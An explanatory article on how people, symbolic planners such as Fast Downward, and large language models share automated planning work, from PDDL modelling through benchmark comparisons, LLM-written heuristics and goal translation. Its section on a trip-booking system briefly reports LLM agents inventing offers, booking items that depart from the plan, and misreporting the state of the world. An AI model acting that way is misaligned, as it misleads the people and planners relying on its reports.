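# Dividing planning work among people, symbolic planners and large language models

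## What do people, symbolic planners and language models each do in a joint planning loop?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs can find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. For most of the field's history, these programs were symbolic planners, which search a formal description of which actions exist, when each is possible and what it changes. Since the early 2020s, large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text, have also been used for parts of this work. An LLM can propose a plan, translate a request in ordinary English into the planner's notation, or criticise a finished plan in words. People set the goals, know things that nobody has written down, and are usually responsible for the result.

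A person, a symbolic planner and an LLM can therefore produce a plan together, and they can split the work in many ways. A small example shows most of the choices.

### An ambulance, two patients and four units of fuel

A river is in flood. An ambulance stands at hospital H with 4 units of fuel and room for one patient at a time. Two patients wait at clinic C. Two roads join H and C: the bridge road, which costs 1 unit of fuel per drive, and the ridge road, which costs 2. Both patients have to reach the hospital. This plan gets them there:

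| Step | Action | Fuel left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from H to C by the bridge | 3 |
| 2 | Load patient 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Drive from C to H by the bridge | 2 |
| 4 | Unload patient 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Drive from H to C by the bridge | 1 |
| 6 | Load patient 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Drive from C to H by the bridge | 0 |
| 8 | Unload patient 2 | 0 |

There is no slack, because the ambulance needs at least four drives at one patient per trip, and taking the ridge even once would raise the total to 5 units.

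*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definition of a planning problem as a tuple $(S, A, T, s_{init}, G)$, consisting of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that maps a state and an action to the next state, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions $(a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1})$ such that $s_0 = s_{init}$, each $s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i)$, and $s_n$ is in $G$. For the ambulance, $n$ is 8. A state records where the ambulance is (two possibilities), where the patients are (eight, since at most one can be on board) and how much fuel remains (five levels), which makes 80 states. $G$ contains every state in which both patients are at H, at any fuel level.

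### Writing the problem down in PDDL

A symbolic planner needs all this in a formal notation. The standard one is the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed for a planning competition in 1998. Their manual, *PDDL*, gives its purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain, meaning which predicates there are, which actions are possible and what the actions do. (A predicate is a statement that holds or fails in a given state, such as "the ambulance is at H".)

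A PDDL model has two parts. The domain description holds whatever is common to all problems of one sort, including the actions. The problem description holds a single case: these two patients, these two roads, 4 units of fuel, and the goal `(and (at patient1 H) (at patient2 H))`. In the domain description, driving might look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?a - ambulance ?r - road ?from ?to - place)
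  :precondition (and (at ?a ?from)
                     (connects ?r ?from ?to)
                     (open ?r)
                     (>= (fuel ?a) (cost ?r)))
  :effect       (and (not (at ?a ?from))
                     (at ?a ?to)
                     (decrease (fuel ?a) (cost ?r))))
```

The names with question marks are variables, which the planner replaces with particular objects. The preconditions require the ambulance to be at the starting place, an open road to join the two places, and the tank to hold enough fuel for the drive. The effects move the ambulance and lower the fuel level. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same, so a patient on board stays on board. The limit of one patient belongs in a separate `load` action, which would require the ambulance to be empty.

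The fuel arithmetic needs PDDL2.1, the 2002 version of the language, which added numerical variables and actions with a duration, arranged in levels of expressivity, according to *PDDL2.1*, a page from ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. But most planners handle only STRIPS, the oldest core of the language, or a small extension of it, according to Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. In STRIPS, an action just adds and deletes facts. A modeller with such a planner can still represent the tank by listing five fuel levels as objects and having each drive move the ambulance one or two places down the list. PDDL3, from 2006, added trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole course of a plan, so a dispatcher's "patient 2 arrives first" can also be expressed formally.

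### Sound and complete, but only in the model

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid in the domain model, meaning that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. A planner is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists in the domain model. Neither property implies the other. A program that never returns anything is sound but not complete, while one that returns every possible sequence of actions is complete, but most of its output is invalid. A checker is sound if it never passes an invalid plan. The usual choice is a validator such as VAL, which steps through a plan and tests each action against the model.

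Both definitions apply only to the domain model, which may not match the real situation. Suppose the river has covered the bridge but the problem description still lists `(open bridge)`. A sound planner will return the eight-action plan and a sound validator will pass it, but the ambulance won't be able to cross. If somebody corrects the entry, a complete planner will correctly report that the model has no plan, because four drives over the ridge use 8 units of fuel. A workable plan may still exist, since the clinic may have a fuel pump that nobody entered in the model, or both patients may be well enough to ride together.

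A complete planner may also run out of time or memory before it finds a plan that exists. Neither soundness nor completeness guarantees a good plan. With more fuel in the tank, a sound and complete planner could return a plan with an unnecessary round trip, unless someone has asked for an optimal plan and the planner can guarantee one.

### The loop, step by step

Joint planning has eight steps: state the goal, formalise it, search for a plan, check the plan, explain it, approve it, execute it, and replan when something changes. More than one party could do almost any of these steps.

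A person normally sets the goal. An LLM can help the person specify it, for instance by asking whether both patients are equally urgent. Aghzal and colleagues also describe systems in which the LLM breaks a long task into intermediate goals. A symbolic planner takes whatever goal it is given.

Formalising the goal means writing the problem description, and the domain description too if none exists. A person trained in PDDL can do this, but few dispatchers have that training. *Leveraging LLMs for Collaborative Human-AI Decision Making* (Favier, Verma and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for expert knowledge of formal languages among the obstacles to using symbolic planners. An LLM can write the files instead. The planner cannot write them, but its error messages can help the LLM correct them. In the method of *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026),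 an LLM translates the task, and a validator and a planner test whether the result parses and has a solution. The system turns their diagnostics into instructions for local repairs until the test succeeds or a fixed budget runs out. These tests catch naming errors, such as `Hospital` where the file defines `H`. They may miss a goal that omits patient 2, because the file still parses and the planner finds a valid four-action plan that leaves that patient at the clinic. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) had LLMs translate goals that video game testers had written informally. They traced the occasional failures to ambiguous language and to limits in what the domain description could express.

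Symbolic planners search for a plan. They start from the initial state, apply actions whose preconditions hold, and continue from the resulting states, using a heuristic (an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal) to choose which state to try next. An experienced dispatcher could also write down the eight actions unaided, and an LLM can produce a plan directly. In *A Framework for Neurosymbolic Robot Action Planning using Large Language Models*, Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni (2023) trained GPT-3, an early LLM, on plans from a symbolic planner to generate a plan one action at a time, so that a robot could start moving before the plan was complete. Starting early is risky when fuel is short. If the ambulance sets off over the ridge, it reaches C with 2 units of fuel left, brings patient 1 home over the bridge with 1 left, returns with 0, and is stuck at the clinic with patient 2. A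 planner that has to finish the whole plan first would have rejected that start.

A validator is the natural choice for checking whether the plan is valid in the model. It checks every precondition, as the right-hand column of the table above does for fuel. Other questions about a plan fall outside the model. Aghzal and colleagues see a use for LLMs as critics of style and of preferences that people find hard to formalize. LLM-Modulo, a framework that pairs an LLM's guesses with external checkers, depends on this checking step. A person can also check the plan against the model or against what they know of the roads.

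Next, somebody has to explain the plan to whoever will approve it. A planner's raw output is a list of lines such as `(drive ambulance1 bridge H C)`, which an LLM can turn into sentences. An LLM can also restate the formal goal in ordinary language, called back-translation, so that the dispatcher can see whether it still mentions both patients. Neither job requires an LLM. A map showing the route explains much of the plan, and fixed templates can produce readable sentences from PDDL. A colleague who has followed the planning can also explain the plan and the goal.

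A person usually approves the plan, though this is not a technical requirement. An organisation could let software approve routine plans that meet written conditions, or authorise an LLM to do so.

In this example an ambulance crew executes the plan, but in other settings a robot or another program might. Someone or something also has to check whether each action had the effect that the model predicts. A fuel sensor can do part of this checking. Aghzal and colleagues cite systems in which an LLM judges whether an action's preconditions hold and then monitors the action's effects.

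Suppose the bridge then closes while the ambulance is at C with patient 1 on board and 3 units of fuel in the tank. The ridge road gets them to H with 1 unit left, which is not enough for any further drive. A symbolic planner can establish this very quickly once a person, a sensor or an LLM reading the road reports has changed the entry for the bridge. It cannot find more fuel, send for a boat or settle for one patient today. Those are changes to the model or the goal, so everyone has to return to the first two steps.

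### What each party brings, and how it fails

In *TRAINS-95*, Ferguson, Allen and Miller (1996) explained why neither a person nor a program could do such planning well alone. People face more data than they can sift and plans with more details than they can track. They also lose count of fuel units, and they tire. Automated planners cope better with scale but need a fully specified starting situation, and people make many planning decisions intuitively, in ways nobody can quantify. In their account, people contribute knowledge of the high-level goals and of ways to reach them.

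*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) credits symbolic planners with rigorous search and guarantees of correctness. Their standard weakness is that the number of possible states grows quickly as problems get larger. The ambulance problem has 80 states with two patients, 258,048 with ten patients and 20 units of fuel, and about 946 million with twenty patients and 40 units. Good heuristics avoid visiting most of these states, but Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni point out that frequent replanning still takes a lot of computation, especially because a symbolic planner delivers either the whole plan or nothing. Symbolic planners also fail less visibly when their model of the world is wrong, as with the flooded bridge, because the wrong plans they produce look exactly like right ones.

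*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* assigns LLMs the parts of planning that need common sense and an understanding of what words mean. An LLM can turn "get those two out before dark" into something close to a formal goal, with no prior work on ambulances. But nothing in the way it generates text guarantees that every precondition holds, so its plans are neither sound nor complete by construction, even if they are often right. Aghzal and colleagues warn of a similar risk in translation, where even a faithful translator may miss subtle details of what the user meant. They also concluded in early 2025 that LLMs are not well suited to planning on their own. Stronger models have since made that conclusion out of date, but their better scores still don't guarantee that a plan's preconditions hold.

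### How people and planners shared the work before LLMs

Researchers were dividing planning between people and programs decades before LLMs, and called it *mixed-initiative* planning. Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the term to Carbonell, who used it in 1970 for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. They note that researchers have not agreed on a definition since. A workable one, from the essay collection *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, is a flexible strategy in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time.

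In TRAINS-95, which Ferguson and colleagues built at the University of Rochester, a manager looked at a map of North American cities and rail lines and told the program, by voice, keyboard or mouse, where the trains had to go. In one recorded session, the manager asked for a train from Chicago to Detroit. The program drew a route through Toledo and reported that bad weather there would add five hours, which the manager accepted. Later the program drew a route through Cincinnati, where construction was delaying traffic, and the manager asked for a different one. The program had no information about how much a delay mattered, so it reported each one and the manager decided whether to accept it.

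The Rochester group derived a four-step loop from dialogues like this. The participants focus on one goal, gather constraints on the solution, produce a concrete plan as soon as they can do so efficiently, and then criticise, correct or accept it. The early "straw plan" was unusual because many planners of the time put off commitments for as long as possible. The group found it more efficient to propose a plan and let people object to it, as committees do.

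They also analysed an hour of conversation between pairs of people solving such problems without a computer. Only 23% of the utterances suggested actions for the plan, while 25% evaluated and compared options and 13% established the state of the world. The sample is small and they call the analysis informal, but the result fits their argument that finding a path from a known start to a fixed goal is a modest part of what people do when they plan together.

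Sixteen undergraduates who had never used TRAINS-95 tested it after watching a two-minute training video, and 73 of their 80 sessions ended with a successful route plan. This shows that people could work with the system, but not that the partnership planned better than a program alone, because the researchers had deliberately weakened the route planner so that the manager would have to step in. The planner could plan only segments of fewer than four hops, and it chose among the possible paths at random. The researchers said that a perfect planner for this small railway would have been easy to build.

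The successor, TRIPS, handled harder problems. Its best-known scenario was evacuating an imaginary island, Pacifica, by truck and helicopter before a hurricane. Ferguson and Allen (2000), in *The Pacifica Domain*, valued the setting because they could raise its difficulty until people would struggle and TRIPS could not find a solution by itself. Ferguson and Allen (1999), in *TRIPS*, reported that most of the system's value came from revising plans as new constraints came up, with a fast simulator to detect problems. Planning from scratch mattered less because users could not state their goals fully in advance.

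In *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, Allen and Ferguson deliberately gave up completeness. They accepted a planner that sometimes missed a plan, provided that the user and system could work towards one together, but it had to be able to represent, validate and extend a correct plan that a person proposed. They also wanted *plan stability*, meaning that a new constraint should change the plan as little as possible, because users become confused and frustrated when a program computes a new optimum after every remark. If a dispatcher adds a third patient, for example, the first two trips should stay the same where possible. Allen and Ferguson reported that untrained users had a good chance of producing a useful evacuation plan, but generally no faster than they would have with another person who had the same information.

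Later work extended the approach. Around 2000, the Rochester group began adapting TRIPS to emergency dispatch in Monroe County, New York, with ambulances, road crews and floods, but acknowledged that planners at the time could not handle dispatching on a realistic scale. Ferguson and Allen (2007) argued in *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving* that carrying out and repairing a plan are also collaborative, so a tool that only constructs plans is of limited use. In *Neptune* (Berry, Bulka and colleagues, 2008), the user, a planner and a scheduler react to one another's changes until the plan is acceptable.

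These systems had no easy way to turn ordinary language into input for the planner. TRAINS-95 relied on a hand-built vocabulary of 1,700 words, 275 grammar rules and a speech recogniser trained on airline reservations. LLMs replaced that layer almost at once, and many later hybrids use the LLM mainly to write PDDL. *TESS* (2026), which describes a planner for robots and simulated agents, finds that most such methods are still largely limited to small benchmark problems and have difficulty with scenes that contain many objects. Its own planner uses LLMs at several stages of planning, including search.

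## Which of them should search for the plan?

Through 2024, the evidence clearly favored the symbolic planner. Much of it came from PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a robot arm restacks blocks one at a time, no problem had more than five blocks or needed more than 16 steps, yet Valmeekam and colleagues found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid. When they disguised the puzzle by renaming its actions and objects, the scores fell almost to zero. Names make no difference to a symbolic planner, so the drop suggested that the LLMs were relying on familiar wording rather than working out what each action did. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in 2024 that LLMs can't plan by themselves, though they can propose plans for other programs to check.

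Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, did better. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* tested nine LLMs on 93 problems from older planning competitions. GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking tied for the best LLM result, each solving 63.4% of the problems. The symbolic planner Fast Downward solved all but two, with a ten-minute limit per problem.

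### Frontier models against competition winners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used a much harder test and got a different answer. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the models had seen the tasks in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each LLM received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A task counted as solved if VAL accepted the plan, whatever its length.

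Three symbolic planners attempted the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. LAMA is the usual baseline in studies of LLM planning, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. LAMA solved 204 tasks and DecStar solved 227. The table compares Scorpion Maidu with two of the LLMs, both with the original names and with random strings in their place.

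| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restack blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
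| Sokoban (push boxes in a maze) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect tools along a corridor) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **All 360** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks, from a single attempt at each, is too small to show that it is the better planner. But LLMs can now plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved one more than LAMA. The newest model Corrêa and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so later models may do better.

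The totals hide large differences between domains. Gemini solved every Spanner task, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Spanner, an agent walks down a corridor, picking up spanners to tighten the nuts at a gate. Each spanner works only once and the agent cannot turn back, so walking past a spanner can make the goal impossible. The rule "pick up everything you pass" solves the problem, and anyone who reads the description can find it. But many symbolic planners rely on a heuristic called FF, which estimates the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never make anything false. A used spanner would then still work, so one seems enough for all the nuts, and the estimate does not penalize leaving the others behind.

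In Miconic and Rovers, however, symbolic planning has the advantage. All three symbolic planners solved every Miconic task, while Gemini solved 36. In Rovers, LAMA solved 34 tasks and Gemini solved 16. Plan length may be part of the reason, since one wrong step makes a plan invalid and LAMA's longest plans had 1,438 steps in Miconic and 1,194 in Rovers. If its errors were independent, a model that got each step right 99.9% of the time would complete a 1,000-step plan without a mistake only about 37% of the time. But length can't be the whole explanation. Gemini did better than Scorpion Maidu in Blocksworld, where plans are about as long as in Rovers, and GPT-5 produced one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

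Scorpion Maidu and Gemini performed about equally well in Transport, the domain most like the ambulance problem. Scorpion Maidu solved 33 tasks, and Gemini solved 30 with the original names and 34 with disguised ones. Gemini's higher score on the disguised version is probably chance, so differences of three or four tasks are weak evidence.

### Do the models just remember these domains?

The 360 tasks were new, but the PDDL descriptions of their eight domains have been public for years. An LLM might therefore remember a method for Blocksworld without being able to plan in a domain it has never seen. The disguised tasks partly test this. Without the names, DeepSeek-R1's total fell from 157 to 93, GPT-5's fell by about a quarter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only 6%. So names still help, but the strongest model depends on them much less than GPT-4 did.

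Disguising the names does not always hide the domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. With the names disguised, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks overall in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If memory explained the disguised scores, it should have lost fewer tasks in the domains it recognised, so this is good evidence against simple recall. The result doesn't show how the models would do in a domain that nobody has published, such as one an ambulance service had written for its own vehicles and roads.

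These scores also come from the largest models. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) extended PlanBench with more LLMs and harder domains, and looked at where the plans went wrong. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule at the first action. Plans had an average of 3.55 executable actions, while the optimal plans averaged 9.47. In one example, Gemma 4 26B tried to pick up a block from the table when the block was on top of another. A dispatch centre that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps because a flood has cut its internet connection, should not expect Gemini's results.

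### What a symbolic planner still offers

Symbolic search needs far fewer computing resources. The symbolic planners in the comparison ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that LLM planning uses orders of magnitude more energy. Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) on a single disguised task. The difference hardly matters for one ambulance plan a day, but a system that replans whenever a road report comes in would use the extra energy and wait for the answer every time.

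Soundness is another advantage of symbolic planners. When a symbolic planner fails, it returns nothing, so the failure is obvious, whereas an LLM that fails may return something that looks like a finished plan.

A complete planner can also prove that no plan exists. In the flooded bridge example, a dispatcher can rely on that proof and send for a boat. An LLM can say that a task is impossible, but somebody has to check that claim, and VAL can't do it because there is no plan to step through. In the 93-problem test, GPT-o1 sometimes concluded that a problem had no solution, while Fast Downward found plans for all but two of the problems.

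Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, give a reason to expect this weakness to last longer than others. They gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others were about the whole space of states, such as whether a fact can ever become true or which facts every plan must pass through. They then asked whether one underlying ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities fitted better, in a model where the chance that LLM $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

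$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_{i1} - b_{j1}) \cdot \sigma(\theta_{i2} - b_{j2})$$

Here $\theta$ is the LLM's level of each ability, $b$ is how much of that ability the question requires, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. An LLM with a 90% chance of getting the first part of a question right and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly 18% of the time.

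Larger models and longer reasoning improved the handling of single steps but barely improved reasoning about what is reachable, which matters for proving that no plan exists. Giving the models files for recording visited states and dead ends didn't raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models where that setup worked. The models were much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, so frontier models may already have improved where these did not.

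### Finding the cheapest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, but some tasks need the best one. With exactly 4 units of fuel, the ambulance can't take a detour. A search method called A\* is the standard way to guarantee an optimal plan, meaning one with the lowest total cost. For each state, A\* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it always continues from the state with the lowest sum. If the estimate is *admissible*, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete plan that A\* selects is optimal. Corrêa and colleagues say they know of no purely generative method with this guarantee, and that symbolic planners still have a decisive advantage here.

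Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, challenged part of this picture. They work at Google DeepMind and tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems for which they could calculate the cheapest plan directly. In most of their problems, the blocks needed for the goal sit in separate towers under other blocks. Moving each covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does stacking each goal block after the first. The optimal cost is therefore

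$$C_{opt} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{T}} 2 \cdot depth(b) + 2(|\mathcal{T}| - 1)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of goal blocks and $depth(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of $b$. In one of their problems, two goal blocks lie under seven and three others, so the cheapest plan has $14 + 6 + 2 = 22$ actions.

Gemini found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA had serious difficulty at about 25 blocks, and an A\* planner solved none of the problems. Gemini's reasoning token count grew in proportion to plan length, at about 47 per step. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works through the problem one tower at a time.

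This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The symbolic planners had only 60 seconds per problem, against 30 minutes in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. The problems can also be solved with a simple recipe, clearing each tower and then stacking, which a short program written for this puzzle could follow without any search. Bohnet and colleagues describe the plans as tracking the optimum almost perfectly, but they also report that in the series with growing numbers of goal blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems and only 21% optimally, so little more than a third of its valid plans were optimal. When they put two goal blocks in the same tower, which made the recipe work less neatly, the optimal share fell to 10% and valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

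It can also be hard to tell whether an LLM's plan is optimal. Bohnet and colleagues had a formula to compare it with, but a dispatcher with twelve patients and three ambulances doesn't, and would need an optimal planner to check.

An LLM that chooses one action at a time and carries it out immediately has a further problem. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that choosing whatever looks best at each step can give results arbitrarily far from the optimum on long tasks. Keeping several promising options open at each step doesn't remove the problem, but looking even one step ahead strictly improves the choice. This result applies to agents that act as they go, whereas the LLMs in the two comparisons above could think through the entire plan before they answered.

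### Time and numbers

None of these tests covers everything a real ambulance plan needs. Corrêa and colleagues used actions that happen instantly and left planning with time and numbers as an open challenge. PDDL2.1 represents time with *durative actions*. A drive over the bridge could take ten minutes, require fuel at the start and an open bridge throughout, and put the ambulance at the clinic only at the end. Two ambulances could then drive at the same time, and the planner would have to make sure they don't both need the only free loading bay. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) applies this kind of model to floods, and its evaluation uses two symbolic planners, Temporal Fast Downward and FAPE.

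Good results on problems with instantaneous actions may not carry over to problems where actions take time. An LLM has to keep track of more things at once, and a plan can fail because two actions overlap by a minute. For a flood plan with deadlines, a temporal planner is the safer choice until someone has tested LLMs on the same problems.

### When search takes too long, or has no model

Symbolic planners also have limits. Even Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved with 30 minutes for each. Planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

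When a formal model exists, a symbolic planner and an LLM can both search for the plan. Gemini did better than Scorpion Maidu in four of the eight domains and worse in the other four. Using the better of the two in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. That figure depends on knowing the results in advance, but a system can get the same benefit by trying both. It makes sense to start with the symbolic planner because it uses little compute and often finishes in seconds. If it runs out of time, an LLM can attempt the task, and VAL can test the result. If the symbolic planner proves that no plan exists, there is no point in asking the LLM to find one in the same model.

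The other limit is that a symbolic planner needs a formal model. An LLM can plan from a description in ordinary English, which could be useful when nobody has time to write PDDL. The frontier results don't measure how well it does this, because the LLMs in those tests received complete and correct PDDL files, and VAL used the same files to reject invalid plans. An LLM working only from an English description could have a success rate much lower than 245 in 360, and nobody could check its plans automatically.

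### LLMs that write the search heuristic

An LLM can also improve the search without producing any plans. Symbolic planners depend heavily on their heuristic. A general heuristic such as FF works in any domain but doesn't account for some facts that are obvious to a person, such as that each spanner can be used only once. Experts can write a special heuristic for each domain, but doing so takes skill and time.

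Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, used LLMs to write heuristics for a planner. For each domain, they sent the same prompt 25 times, with the domain description, two sample problems and examples of heuristics from other domains. Each reply was a Python function. A program tried all 25 functions on training problems and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used that function for every new problem in the domain without calling the LLM again.

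For the ambulance, such a function might count four actions for every patient still at the clinic: drive there, load, drive back, unload. At the start this gives 8, which is right. The function ignores fuel, so it rates the ridge road as highly as the bridge. A planner that used it might explore the ridge first, run out of fuel in the simulation, and go back to try the bridge. A bad heuristic can slow the search in this way, but the planner still checks every precondition, so it would never return an invalid plan, such as one with an impossible drive.

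The best set of heuristics came from DeepSeek-R1 and solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 243 for FF in the same planner. Many of the test problems were far larger than any in training, with up to 488 blocks compared with at most 29. In Spanner, the LLM's function solved 70 of 90 problems and FF solved 30. In Floortile, it solved only 4 and FF solved 10. All the experiments together cost about $7 in LLM fees.

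The frontier test uses the same eight domains, and Corrêa and colleagues drew both sets of tasks from the same ranges of difficulty, so the results can be roughly compared even though the tasks weren't identical. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the plans itself, it solved 44% of the tasks. When it wrote heuristics for a slow Python planner, the planner solved 52%. The share solved with heuristics was higher in Miconic (100%, against 60%) but lower in Childsnack (24%, against 73%), so here too the better arrangement depends on the domain.

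Since then, the approach has spread to heuristics that work in any domain. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had LLMs rewrite C++ heuristics over 320 rounds, keeping versions that were either fast or well informed as starting points for further changes. A run cost between $16 and $33 on average. In eight domains outside the training set, the best evolved heuristic solved more problems than the strongest human-designed one. Oddly, runs that started from a heuristic with no useful information did better than runs that started from the FF heuristic. Gestrin and Seipp tested each heuristic alone in a simple search, while the best planners combine several, so it isn't yet clear how much a full planner would gain. They suggest leaving direct planning by LLMs to one-off tasks where formal guarantees matter less. An ambulance service,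 which solves similar problems every day, would quickly recover the cost of a heuristic.

Optimal planning needs more care, because an estimate that is too high can make A\* miss an optimal plan. Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) use an LLM without this risk in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*. The LLM's program only chooses which parts of the problem to look at, and the planner computes the estimates by solving these smaller problems exactly.

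Suppose the planner wants to save fuel. One small problem might contain just the ambulance and patient 1, and its cheapest solution uses 2 units. The same is true for patient 2. Adding the two gives 4, the correct answer when the ambulance holds one patient. If it held both, the true cost would be 2, and the sum would be too high. The planner therefore divides the cost of each drive between the small problems:

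$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cost_i(\ell) \leq cost(\ell)$$

for every action $\ell$. With an even split, each small problem contributes 1 unit and the estimate is 2, which is never too high in either case. A poor choice of parts makes the estimate less informative, but A\* still returns an optimal plan. The LLM-written programs matched or beat the best existing method in four of seven domains, and the planner could evaluate each state much faster than with the strongest alternatives.

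LLMs can also help during the search. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a program splits a large problem into smaller ones and gives them to Fast Downward one by one. The system uses the LLM only when Fast Downward runs out of time on one of them. The LLM can either choose a possible next action or predict a state on the way to the goal, such as "patient 1 is at the hospital and the ambulance has 2 units of fuel left". Predicting states worked better, but it can lose completeness because a wrong prediction may send the planner towards a dead end. If the LLM predicts that patient 1 is at the hospital with only 1 unit of fuel left, the planner can reach that state by taking the ridge once, which strands patient 2.

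### Planners that direct LLM agents

The roles can also be reversed, with the symbolic planner deciding what has to happen and LLM agents doing the work. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues built a small trip-booking system of this kind in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*. The planner, Fast Downward, makes the overall plan, such as a flight, then a taxi, then a hotel. Each action is a call to an LLM agent, which looks through the available offers and picks one. The agent has information that the planner's PDDL model leaves out, such as the traveller's budget, and the PDDL model doesn't have to list every flight.

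An agent can carry out an action without producing the result that the plan assumed. Daneshi and colleagues divide these failures into two types. Sometimes the agent books nothing, perhaps because it invented an offer or got stuck in its reasoning, and the system tries again. The other type is more serious because the agent makes a real booking that doesn't fit the plan. For example, it may choose a different flight to save money, or book a taxi that arrives at the hotel at the wrong time. A monitoring program checks for such conflicts after every booking. If the agent chose a different item, the system keeps the booking, updates the PDDL problem and replans the remaining steps. If the times clash, it removes the latest booking before replanning.

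Another LLM agent updates the PDDL problem, so the planner depends on an LLM to describe the world correctly. If that agent records a booking that never happened, Fast Downward will produce a correct plan for the wrong situation, just as it would if the model listed a flooded bridge as open. Daneshi and colleagues acknowledge that agents can misreport the state of the world and that standard planners have no good way to represent this uncertainty. Their system also can't yet undo earlier bookings when the money runs out. They present it as a demonstration of feasibility and give no success rates, so we can't tell how often replanning saves a trip.

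## Who should turn a request into a formal problem?

Somebody has to write the formal model that symbolic planners and validators depend on. This means translating the goal, the constraints and the domain model, and mistakes in some of these do more damage than mistakes in others.

The dispatcher has a new goal for every task. People often think of constraints on how to reach the goal, such as "patient 1 must arrive first", only after they see a plan they dislike. An ambulance service can write its domain model once and use it for years, but a mistake in the model can spoil any plan that depends on it.

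A dispatch system may be able to fill in the objects and initial state from its own records. Otherwise, whoever translates the goal usually has to write them too.

### Translating goals

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later systems follow. A human expert writes the domain file. The LLM receives an English description of one problem, along with a worked example from the same domain that pairs a description with its PDDL file. It writes the new problem file, Fast Downward searches for a plan, and the LLM turns the plan back into English. Liu and colleagues saw PDDL as another language, so they treated writing the problem file as translation, which LLMs were already good at.

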